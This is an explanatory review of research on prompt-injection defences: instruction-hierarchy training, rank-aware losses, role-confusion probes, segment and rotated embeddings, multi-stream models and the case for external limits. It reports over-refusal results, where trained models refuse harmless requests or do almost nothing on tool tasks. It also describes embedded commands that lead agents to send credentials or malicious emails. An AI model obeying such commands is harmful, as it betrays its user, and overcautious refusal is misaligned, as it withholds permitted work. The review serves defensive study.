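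"The Instruction Hierarchy" was the first study to train a model to rank instructions by source. The OpenAI team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are dated, but later projects have borrowed their methods for creating training data.

To create training examples with aligned instructions, the researchers have a model write compound requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split each one into smaller instructions, such as "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They place these instructions at different ranks and train the assistant to give the same response it would have given to the whole request. This teaches the assistant that it should often follow lower-ranked instructions.

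For misaligned instructions, the target is the response that the assistant would have given if it had never seen them. In tasks such as translation, the researchers obtained it by context distillation:

1. They gave the model a text containing an embedded command, together with an extra message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as part of the text.
2. They threw away the responses in which the command had worked anyway, with GPT-4 as the judge.
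3. They trained the model on the remaining responses without the extra message.

In this way, the model learns to do by default what it could previously do only when told. When asked to translate a text that contained an order, the trained model translated the order instead of obeying it. For web browsing, the researchers trained a second model to plant commands in search results and kept the original answers as the training targets.

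They compared the result with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had received similar training without the hierarchy data. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including commands in the output of tools other than the browser. A system message that stated the hierarchy improved robustness much less than the training did. The trained model followed harmless lower-ranked instructions nearly as often as the comparison model on most tests, but it did worse on innocent questions about its system message and on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

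### Losses that take rank into account

All of these methods treat one violation as being as bad as another. Bolliger and Jäger's loss makes some count for more. Their five ranks, from the top, are platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. They number them 0 to 4 and record, for each training pair, the rank i that the preferred response follows and the lower rank j that the rejected response follows. The loss subtracts a margin that depends on both:

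loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] − δ(i, j))

A larger margin means that training has to push the two responses further apart before the loss becomes small. In the linear version, δ = α(j − i), so only the gap in rank matters. The bilateral version also takes account of how high the overridden source stands, with δ = α(j − i)(4 − i). Both use α = 0.3, which gives these margins:

| Sources in conflict | Linear margin | Bilateral margin |
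|---|---|---|
| Platform rules and tool output | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Developer and tool output | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Platform rules and developer | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| User and tool output | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The invoice email is a conflict between tool output and a user, so it gets the smallest margin in either version. That choice is questionable for an email assistant, but it makes sense if the main worry is that someone will override the platform's safety rules.

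The researchers tested every pair of ranks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adherence is the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher rank and not the lower one, averaged over the ten pairs. To measure over-refusal, they replaced the conflicting text with compatible text and counted refusals:

| Version | Adherence | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Linear margin | 71.9% | 2.4% |
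| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 5.7% |
| Linear margin, three ranks | 77.8% | 7.4% |
| Linear margin, without rank embeddings | 67.7% | 57.6% |

Each row comes from one training run, so the bilateral version's 2.4-point lead in adherence could easily be chance. The halving of over-refusal is more interesting. The linear margin lowered over-refusal further but lost almost ten points of adherence, so adding a margin is not in itself an improvement.

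The last row concerns a separate component called a segment embedding, which adds a learned signal for the source's rank to every token. Without it, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests, and its adherence in conflicts between user and tool output fell below its level before training, even though the special tokens at the boundaries were still present. Marking every token seems to have helped the model connect a passage with its rank, at least in this one model.

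The original Llama's adherence score of only 24.5% exaggerates the gain from training, because the model had never seen the new special tokens and gave no answer in about half the conflicts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, without the tokens, the original scored 66.0% and the bilateral version 79.3%. This 13-point gain is a better guide to what the model learned about resolving conflicts.

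### Conflicts that wording cannot settle

Choosing the conflicts more carefully can also improve training. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues divide a task into goals (what to accomplish) and constraints (limits on how to do it). "Summarise this paper" is a goal, and "in exactly three bullets" is a constraint. Training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

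To fill the gap, the researchers collected 99 simple text-processing instructions and paired them so that each applies to the message containing the other. For example, the system message might be an instruction to put the user's message in capital letters, while the user's message is an instruction to repeat the system message without its vowels. The good response is then the user's message in capitals, and the bad response is the system message without its vowels. A short program carries out each instruction, so the researchers could compute both responses exactly. The 99 instructions make 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs, of which 9,544 remained after the researchers removed those with empty or identical responses.

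Every pair also appears with the roles reversed, so that the other instruction is the one to follow. A model therefore can't learn from the wording which instruction to obey. This addresses the weakness of ordinary training data, which reward the any-command rule and the user-only rule equally. But the system message always comes first, so a model could do just as well on these items by obeying the earlier message. That rule would fail in a long conversation, where the user's newest request comes after old tool output.

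Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it with the same loss function as SecAlign. They measured conflict resistance, which is performance with a conflict divided by performance on the same task without one. A model that completes 80% of tasks without a conflict and 60% with one scores 75%. On four benchmarks outside the training data, resistance rose by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma, with gains in all ten categories. Some categories tested commands in tool output, although the training items contained only system and user messages.

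The researchers then added the new pairs to 6,306 examples of the older kinds of conflict from NVIDIA's set. Resistance was 18.0 points higher for Qwen and 10.5 points higher for Gemma than with the older examples alone. The new pairs were therefore not redundant, but the combined set was also more than twice as large, which may explain some of the gain.

The training may have taught some text processing along with obedience to higher-ranked instructions. Before the training, Qwen produced exactly the right response to only 19.8% of the new conflicts. Some of its failures matched neither instruction, and in most of those it had chosen the right task but done it badly. Better text processing can't easily explain the gains on the other benchmarks, because the resistance score divides out a model's ability to do the task at all.

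Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, by +1.7 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Gemma. In a few categories, resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better when someone tried to distract it. The researchers see this as a sign of over-defence and recommend mixing in items without conflicts. They did not test attacks adapted to the trained models.

### IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues made a larger attempt on a commercial model and describe several obstacles to training an instruction hierarchy. A model may fail because the task was too hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong source. A model acting as judge can get subtle conflicts wrong, and the model in training can then earn rewards by exploiting those mistakes. The model in training can also score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

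They address the first two problems with easy tasks that a program can grade. A typical high-ranked instruction is to include the word "kiwi", reply only in a certain data format, or keep a PIN secret. Other tasks combine two to six such requirements, or require the model to extract one piece of information, such as the latest city name in a message, and return it in a fixed form. Each task leaves a space for a lower-ranked message, and its grading program must grade correctly whatever that message contains.

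During training, an attacking model fills the gap with a conflicting message. It tries the message on the current version of the assistant, checks whether the program passes the response, and revises the message. After a limited number of tries, it submits its final version. The assistant then responds several times to the resulting conversation, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more probable. The attacking model never changes, but its messages become harder to resist as the assistant improves, because it needs better ones to succeed.

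To discourage blanket refusal, some tasks contain a harmless request that the attacking model has rewritten to look forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked instruction includes a password and a note that it isn't confidential, and the assistant fails if it refuses to give the password. The training also includes ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the assistant keeps its other abilities.

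The team used the dataset to train GPT-5-Mini. These are the shares of cases in which the model behaved correctly, before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection | 44% | 100% |
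| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |

With a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe responses also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

The most striking result is the gain on the internal injection test, which uses commands meant to make an agent send malicious emails or take other harmful actions. These commands are much closer to the invoice example than a task about the word "kiwi" is. The gain suggests that a model can learn something general from very artificial conflicts, which would answer the worry that training only teaches it to ignore the examples it has seen.

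There are several reasons to be cautious about the perfect score. OpenAI took all of these measurements on its own model, and outsiders can't inspect the internal test. The attacks in that test were fixed in advance, and human testers who kept revising their attacks still succeeded on some of the training tasks. On the public benchmark, the model gained only three points. It had less room to improve there, but the training removed only about a quarter of the failures, compared with all of them on the internal test. OpenAI has published the training dataset, though, so other developers can try it on their own models.

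### The cost of ignoring too much

Guo and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-5-Mini on only some of the tasks. In the table, higher is better in every column, including over-refusal, which here measures how often the model correctly complied:

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the tasks against over-refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
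| Only the two harder kinds of task | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the tasks against over-refusal, the model became slightly more robust and safer, but its over-refusal score fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and its helpfulness from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who looked only at robustness would have picked this version. The model in the bottom row was also trained without these tasks, but it lost much less helpfulness. The simple tasks with a single requirement therefore seem to have caused much of the over-refusal, perhaps because a model can pass many of them by refusing.

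Even the full training made GPT-5-Mini somewhat worse at ordinary chat. Its responses beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71% of the time before the training and 66% afterwards. A score for how well users like the style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same. OpenAI might accept this decline more readily in a model that reads strangers' email than in one that only answers questions.

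The damage can be much larger for assistants that use tools. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) revisited SecAlign with larger models and found that the earlier tests had missed most of it. SecAlign's training had nearly always put the embedded command at the end of the text, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In a conversation with a tool-using assistant, that is often the user's request. Asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, one version of Llama-3.3-70B returned an empty response.

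The repair was to put about half of the commands at the beginning instead, and to use the original model's own answers as training responses. The table shows how Llama-3.3-70B did on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and WASP, a benchmark of web browsing:

| Training responses written by | Position of the command | AgentDojo tasks completed | WASP tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success rate |
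|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 59.8% | 62.2% | 14.7% |
| The model itself | Nearly always last | 15.5% | 48.6% | 0% |
| The model itself | First or last | 84.5% | 59.5% | 1.9% |
| An older OpenAI model | First or last | 15.5% | 48.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | First or last | 57.7% | 59.5% | 7.7% |

The two versions with an attack success rate of 0% completed only 15.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, so they resisted attacks partly by doing very little. The repaired model allowed 1.9% of attacks and completed more tasks than the original, which suggests the training changed how it handles tools in general as well as how it treats embedded commands. GPT-5's responses worked less well as training material than Llama's, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model. Chen and colleagues think a model learns more about security when it doesn't have to learn another model's style at the same time. They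 report a better balance of security and usefulness than SecAlign's on newer models too, including Qwen3.6-27B.

A harder problem is that assistants should follow some embedded instructions. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to build a downloaded project, and the build notes contain instructions to install two packages and run a script. The notes reach the assistant as tool output, which has the lowest rank, but the assistant can't build the project if it ignores them. StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore every instruction in the data section. Wallace and colleagues criticised StruQ for this, and their own definition of an aligned instruction would cover the build notes. But in training for browsing and tool use, they too treated every embedded instruction as misaligned, and they left a finer rule to future work.

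OpenAI's formal rule errs in the other direction, by allowing any instruction that is compatible with the user's request. Installing the packages is compatible with building the program, so the assistant should do it. But if the notes also included an instruction to upload the user's passwords, that would be compatible too. The assistant can't tell the two instructions apart by source, because both come from the same file, so it has to judge which steps serve the user's request.

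A training set could teach this judgement by including both kinds of line, with good responses that follow one and ignore the other. IH-Challenge's tasks against over-refusal are a step towards this, since they reward a model for complying with requests that only look forbidden. One case among the goal-goal results is also encouraging. A user asked Qwen3.5-9B to analyse a project whose introductory file contained an instruction to run an installer. Before training, the model tried to run it, but afterwards it summarised the project and asked the user whether to run the installer.

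That is probably the right response to a request for an analysis. A user who had asked for a build might find the question unnecessary, though answering it would take only a moment. A direct test would give a model the same file with each request and check that it runs the installer only for the build. Andrews's small test of Claude Code, with and without the user's permission, is the closest to this.

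## The view that models misjudge who is speaking

An assistant could rank its sources correctly and still forward the invoice if it treated the line in the supplier's email as something the user had written. Hierarchy training teaches a model whom to follow when instructions conflict, but it assumes the model identifies who wrote each passage from the role tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) dispute this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, arguing that models infer the source of a passage mainly from how it sounds, so they give a command that sounds like a user's the authority of a user even under a tool tag. They call this role confusion.

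The claim matters for defence because a model can resist an embedded command for different reasons. It might identify the email as tool output and treat everything in it as information, whatever the wording. Or it might recognise the command as a kind of attack it saw in training. A test made up of familiar attacks can't distinguish the two, but a model that only recognises familiar attacks should fail when someone finds new wording. Recognition also leads to over-refusal, because a model that treats every request to send a file as suspicious will do so even when the request comes from its own user. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely mostly on recognition.

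### How a role probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it recalculates at every layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to find out what information they contain. Researchers could train one on ordinary conversations to learn how a model represents sources, but user messages both carry user tags and are written the way users write, so the probe could score well by detecting either the tags or the writing style.

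Ye and colleagues removed this ambiguity in four steps:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They wrapped every passage in five different role tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and a tag that marks the model's own reasoning. This gave 1,250 sequences.
3. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded the activation of each token in the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
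4. They trained a linear classifier to tell from a single activation which tag surrounded the token.

The classifier gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

Here h is the activation, wᵣ and bᵣ are numbers learned for role r, and the sum runs over all roles. If the user role scores 2 and the other four score 0, the probability of the user role is about 65%. The words are the same in all five versions of a passage, so the classifier can learn only what the tags change.

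The researchers then applied the probe to real conversations, starting with a short chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the user's messages registered as user text at 74% on average, and the assistant's replies as assistant text at 96%. With the tags removed, the figures were 75% and 92%. When the researchers wrapped the whole chat in user tags, the assistant's replies still registered as assistant text at 92% and as user text at only 1%.

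A larger test came closer to the situation of a command in an email. The researchers took user messages from 200 real conversations, had each model write its own replies, and wrapped everything in tool tags. The table shows how the user messages registered:

| Model | As user text, under user tags | As user text, under tool tags | As tool output, under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
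| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text inside tool tags still registered as user text at 76% to 88%. If tags determined how text registered, the third column would be near zero and the last near 100%. The tags had some effect (12 points in gpt-oss-20b), but style had a much larger one.

These readings don't prove that the model has lost track of the tag. A user tag may lead a model to expect a request, and a real request would then push the activation the same way whatever its tag. The true tag could still be recorded in a part of the activation that this probe doesn't measure. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *ASIDE*, where they trained probes directly to tell instructions from data, using texts chosen to rule out shortcuts based on particular words.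 In an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, the probes could reliably separate the two after several layers. That model also had a prompt explaining which part was which, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model may well have the right information about a text's source and fail to use it.

### Readings and obedience

To test whether role confusion is associated with obedience, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages and gave it a tool for running commands on a computer. Each page contained the same embedded command to send a file of made-up credentials to an outside server. The researchers varied only the text around the command, in 212 ways, and measured how strongly the command registered as user text. Across 1,000 trials, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest readings to 70% in the group with the highest.

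Some of the 212 variants might have been better attacks for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the broad type of variant, and the reading still predicted success. In that regression, a reading ten percentage points higher multiplies the odds of success by e^(0.1 × 6.01), or about 1.8, which would raise an even chance of success to about 65%.

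The readings also predicted the outcome of ordinary conflicts between system and user messages. In 160 such conflicts, the researchers compared how strongly the text registered as system text and as user text before gpt-oss-20b responded. Given one case where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it didn't, a prediction based on these readings ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction based on the number of tokens and 50% for guessing.

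All of these trials used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to mislead. In a separate test on 100 web pages, it followed a standard embedded command 26% of the time, while the other models did so 0% to 2% of the time. Those models included gpt-oss-120b, whose readings in the table are nearly as high as those of gpt-oss-20b. The larger model may represent embedded commands differently from ordinary chat messages, which are what the table measures, or it may mistake the commands' source but still decline to follow them.

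Ye and colleagues would attribute such low rates to memorised attacks. That is plausible, but to establish it they would need to probe the same model before and after hierarchy training. If training made the model better at recognising sources, user-style text under tool tags should register less as user text afterwards. They suggest using probes to evaluate defences this way but leave it to future work. Until someone does it, the large gains that OpenAI reported for GPT-5-Mini could reflect better recognition of either sources or attacks. The probe results also cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

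### From prediction to cause

A probe's reading may predict obedience without causing it. Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed that the reading and the behaviour changed together, but the text could have affected each of them separately. In their experiments with forged reasoning, attacks succeeded far less often when only the style changed. This shows that style affects behaviour, but not that it does so through the activations the probe reads.

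A more direct test changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues did this for a related question in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) and found a large gap between predicting behaviour and controlling it. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no response could satisfy together, such as an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and one to reply in plain prose. They put one in the system message and the other in the user message, and a program checked which one the response followed. Without a conflict, each of the eight models followed the instructions more than 94% of the time. In a conflict, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

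The 10% figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, so the preference for the user describes an older model. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the last activation before the response, which instruction the model would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, where balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight. A prediction based only on the pair of instructions and how they were presented reached 80%. The activations therefore showed when the model was about to follow the system message, even though it nearly always followed the user.

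This is less surprising than it sounds, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model about to write JSON must differ internally from one about to write prose. It doesn't show whether the model knew which instruction came from the developer. Their attempt to control the outcome bears more directly on role probes. They added a direction v, found by a probe, to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

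The number α sets the strength of the push. On the four conflicts in this test, Llama followed the system message in 13.2% of coherent responses without any push. Pushing along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. Pushing along an average of four directions, each learned from a single conflict, raised it to 53.0%, but had little effect in two of the eight arrangements of the conflicts.

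The test covers one older model and four conflicts about format and wording. Still, if changing the best predictor can have so little effect on behavior, a role probe's accuracy is not evidence that the representation it measures controls what the model does. Researchers could test role confusion in the same way by shifting the activations of an embedded command away from the user role, leaving its words unchanged, and checking whether the model stops obeying it.

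### Cues other than style

Besides differing in style from an email, a system message usually comes earlier, carries a different role tag, and may begin with a label such as "operator policy". Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these features while keeping the wording of the instructions fixed. They tested 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters and collected nearly 1.9 million responses. In a typical scenario, the developer, the user, a tool result and a saved note each gave a different rule for capitalising the names in a file. They ran most models both with and without a reasoning stage, and the ranges below cover both settings.

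Position made a great difference. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won in 72% to 95% of the responses that followed either. When the researchers put the same lines in separate messages, the first won in only 23% to 63%. For the developer's line, placed first in the system message, the result depended on the family of models:

| Family | Developer's line wins against a later line |
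|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (five models) | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 (seven models) | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss (two models) | 63% and 76% |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the instruction hierarchy, which may explain their better results, though they also differ from the Qwen models in chat format. The figures leave out responses that followed none of the instructions. Across all usable responses, gpt-oss-20b followed the developer's instruction over the others 35% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b did so 51% of the time.

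The same study provides some evidence that models can apply a ranking to instructions even though they don't apply one to sources by default. In one experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and the model was told that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning followed this rule in 98.5% of the responses that followed any instruction, yet it favoured the developer's line in the system message only 34.7% of the time. This fits the idea that a model can accept a ranking but fail to connect it with the tags. The difference could also arise simply because the researchers gave the model a rule for the numbers but not for the sources.

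The results also cast doubt on one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' conclusions. To isolate the effect of the system role, they compared how often a model followed the system message with how often it followed the first of the same two instructions when both were in the user message. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29 points lower with the system message, so they classed it as "anti-hierarchy". But Laddha and colleagues found that splitting two lines across messages lowered the first line's score by 20 to 61 points, even with no system message involved. Their tests did not include Llama, but the message boundary could account for much of its result.

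Role confusion can also include position as a cue that models use to judge who wrote a piece of text. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b represented untagged text near the start of its input as system text at close to 100%, compared with about 5% for a genuine system message inserted at the 100th token. On this account, the model treats early text as the developer's because the developer's text normally comes first.

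Behaviour doesn't always match those probe readings. When Laddha and colleagues put the developer's line last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time. They followed the same labelled line only 54% to 63% of the time when it was in a user message, also placed last. The role evidently had a large effect, even though the text came late. The comparison with the probe is loose, because gpt-oss has separate system and developer messages and the probe covered only the system role. But it suggests that a model can act on a tag that a probe barely detects.

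In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy placed first won less often in the real system message than as labelled text in a user message. The gap appeared in every model and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The software also puts the tool descriptions in the system message (or, for gpt-oss, the developer message), so the policy's position relative to them may explain part of the gap.

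Other studies found that models also use tone and labels as cues. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, found that models did better when the higher-ranked instruction had the stricter wording and worse when the competing one did. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) tested how GPT-5.5 treats an assertion supplied with a question. The model adopted the assertion 82.6% of the time when it was labeled as a reference, but only 11.0% of the time when it was labeled as an example. The test used assertions rather than commands, but it shows that a fairly recent commercial model can be very sensitive to a one-word label.

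Some of this behaviour can occur without a mistake about who is speaking. A model may correctly identify who wrote the latest message and still follow it because, in most conversations, a new request replaces an old one. When a user's line conflicted with a tool result, gpt-oss-20b followed the user's line 77% of the time and gpt-oss-120b did so 69% of the time. The tool result contained configuration settings, which a model could reasonably treat as binding. The evidence therefore better supports role confusion as one cause of obedience to embedded commands than as a complete explanation.

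Whatever the cause, users would seldom find out about it. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the responses that sided with one of two conflicting lines mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

### Marking the source on every token

If models lose track of role tags, one remedy is to mark the source on every token instead of only at the boundaries between messages. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token before context has affected it. Normally the word "forward" has the same embedding in a user's request and in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer its source from context.

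A segment embedding adds a second list of numbers that depends on the rank of the source:

x = E(token) + s(rank)

Here E(token) is the usual embedding, and s(rank) is a vector the model learns during training. Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of thousands, with (3, 1) for the word "forward" and (0.5, −0.5) for tool output. If "forward" appeared in an email returned by a tool, it would enter the model as the sum, (3.5, 0.5). Wu and colleagues proposed this method, called Instructional Segment Embedding.

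ASIDE, short for Architecturally Separated Instruction-Data Embeddings, changes the embedding by a fixed rotation. Instruction tokens keep their usual embedding, and for data tokens the model uses

x = R · E(token)

where R turns each successive pair of numbers by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). In the example, "forward" is (3, 1) in an instruction and (−1, 3) in an email. The two versions are always at right angles, because a × (−b) + b × a = 0. The rotation doesn't change the distances between data words, so "forward" is still as close to "send" as before. It also adds nothing for the model to learn from scratch.

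Zverev and colleagues trained six pretrained models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-tuning items, without adding examples of embedded commands. The baseline was the same models trained in the usual form, with special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining the two parts. ASIDE raised the separation score, which measures whether a model ignores harmless commands in data, by 12 to 44 points over this baseline, and usefulness changed little in most models. Segment embeddings produced no consistent gain.

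These are the average attack success rates for indirect injection across the six models:

| Test | Usual form | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to its training set | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the last row comes from two models. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 24.3% to 10.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 45.3% to 7.6%, while the other four averaged about 50% with or without ASIDE. Qwen3-8B's baseline also varied widely between training runs. It is the only one of the six models from 2025, so these results can't show whether newer models consistently benefit more.

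Ordinary training items fit the user-only rule and the any-command rule equally well. The ASIDE models trained on the same items as the baseline, with the same loss function, but still moved closer to the user-only rule. Evidently, how the input represents the source of the text affects what a model learns from ambiguous data.

Zverev and colleagues also ran a causal test, which the work on role probes lacks. Using an ASIDE version of Llama-3.1-8B, they took 1,000 cases with a harmless command in the data and gave the command's tokens the embeddings used for instructions. The model carried out almost twice as many of the commands, even though the words stayed the same. An internal mark of source can therefore affect obedience, at least in a model trained to use one.

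Their probes also suggest why rotation worked better than segment embeddings. In the first layer, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly with either method. With segment embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell in later layers to about the level of the ordinary model, but with ASIDE's rotation it stayed higher. However, Bolliger and Jäger's model refused far more harmless requests when they removed its segment embeddings, so segment embeddings may help more when the training data also contain conflicts between sources.

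ASIDE only works if the surrounding software can identify which text is data. It can mark an email that arrives through a mail tool, but if a user pastes the email into a request, its words would count as instructions unless the software could separate them from the user's own. The researchers tested single exchanges and left longer conversations to later work. Their attacks came from existing benchmarks, so no one revised an attack after seeing how an ASIDE model responded.

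### Separate input streams

In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the single sequence of tokens with parallel streams, one for each role. At every step, the model can read a token from each input stream and write one to each output stream, so it can start answering while the user is still typing. Besides improving security, they aim to make the model faster and its reasoning easier to monitor.

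For H streams, the model's probability for all the text is

p(y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᴴ⁾) = Πₕ Πₜ p(yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ | all tokens before step t, in every stream)

where yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is the token at step t of stream h. Each stream counts its positions from zero and has its own learned embedding, which the model adds to every token in that stream. Text in one stream can't pass itself off as the start of another, because no special tokens separate them. Separate counting might also weaken the effects of position that Laddha and colleagues found, though nobody has tested this.

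The separation is limited because, in the formula, the next token in the assistant's stream depends on the earlier tokens in every stream, including any that holds a stranger's email. The email's words can therefore still influence what the model does.

To test the effect on prompt injection, Su and colleagues trained two pretrained models on a version of the Alpaca instruction-tuning set, with no attacks in the data. They compared the results with the same models trained on the same data in a single stream:

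| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, attacks similar to its training set | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Tensor Trust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

A fall of more than 30 points on the StruQ test is large for a method that used no examples of attacks, and the models followed instructions about as well as before or better. But an attack success rate of 42% is still far too high for an assistant with access to someone's mailbox. The method did worst on Gandalf, where separate streams made almost no difference. Of these tests, Gandalf comes closest to using an adaptive tester, because attackers can keep trying to extract one hidden secret.

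The experiment did not test the most relevant case, in which commands arrive in a separate stream for tool output. Its attacks arrived in the user's stream and tried to override the system's stream. The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ten streams, but they used it to study whether outsiders could follow its reasoning and reported no attack success rates for it. They describe their models as relatively small and their training data as tiny by current standards.

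None of these experiments tested segment embeddings, ASIDE or separate streams at frontier scale, or against testers who adapted their attacks to the redesigned model. The largest model in the attack tests had 13 billion parameters. Of the two newer designs, ASIDE would be easier to try on a large model, because a developer can add the rotation to an existing pretrained model before instruction tuning. Separate streams require rewriting conversations in a new format and changing how the model runs.

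## The view that limits must be set outside the model

Hierarchy training, rotated embeddings and separate streams all aim to make a model less likely to obey commands embedded in untrusted text. Some security specialists think that lowering this probability is not enough when an assistant has access to money or private files. They advise developers to assume that an embedded command will sometimes work, and to use ordinary software to limit the damage when it does.

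Simon Willison made this objection in April 2024, when Wallace and colleagues published their hierarchy training. He called it OpenAI's most detailed work on prompt injection so far, but he didn't think "improved" resistance was good enough, because a determined attacker would keep trying until something worked, even with a lower chance of success. The OpenAI team had acknowledged that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

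In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a fuller version of the argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of the centre's technical directors. He warns that developers who think of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection will expect a complete fix that may never come.

### How a database separates commands from data

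SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a command:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If a visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the name early, and the database treats the remaining letters as part of the command. In this case the result is only an error message, but an attacker can close the name on purpose and add their own command.

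The remedy is a parameterised query:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?

The database first parses this command as SQL, which fixes its structure as a search of one table with one empty slot. The website supplies the name separately, and the database compares it with the stored names without parsing it as SQL. No name can therefore add a command, whatever characters it contains, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate particular attacks.

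A language model has no such step. It predicts the next token from all the preceding text, including the stranger's email, and has no mechanism for letting text supply facts while preventing it from changing the task. David C therefore sees training and data marking as attempts to add a distinction the technology doesn't have.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. The email assistant fits this description because it has permission to send the user's files, which the stranger lacks. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A language model would have to make that check by predicting tokens, which is the process the attacker is trying to influence.

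SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their software.

### The average and the worst case

Training lowers an average. If D is the distribution of texts in the training data, the developer reduces

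E[loss(x)], for texts x drawn from D

A security guarantee has to cover the most dangerous text that anyone could write:

max p(obey | x), over all possible texts x

The attacker chooses the input after training has finished and can choose one very unlike the training data. Testing a random sample of inputs can't rule out such attacks. Suppose one wording in a million makes an assistant obey an embedded command. A developer who tests 10,000 wordings at random has a 99% chance of finding none of them, while an attacker can use each failure to choose the next attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks defeated many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

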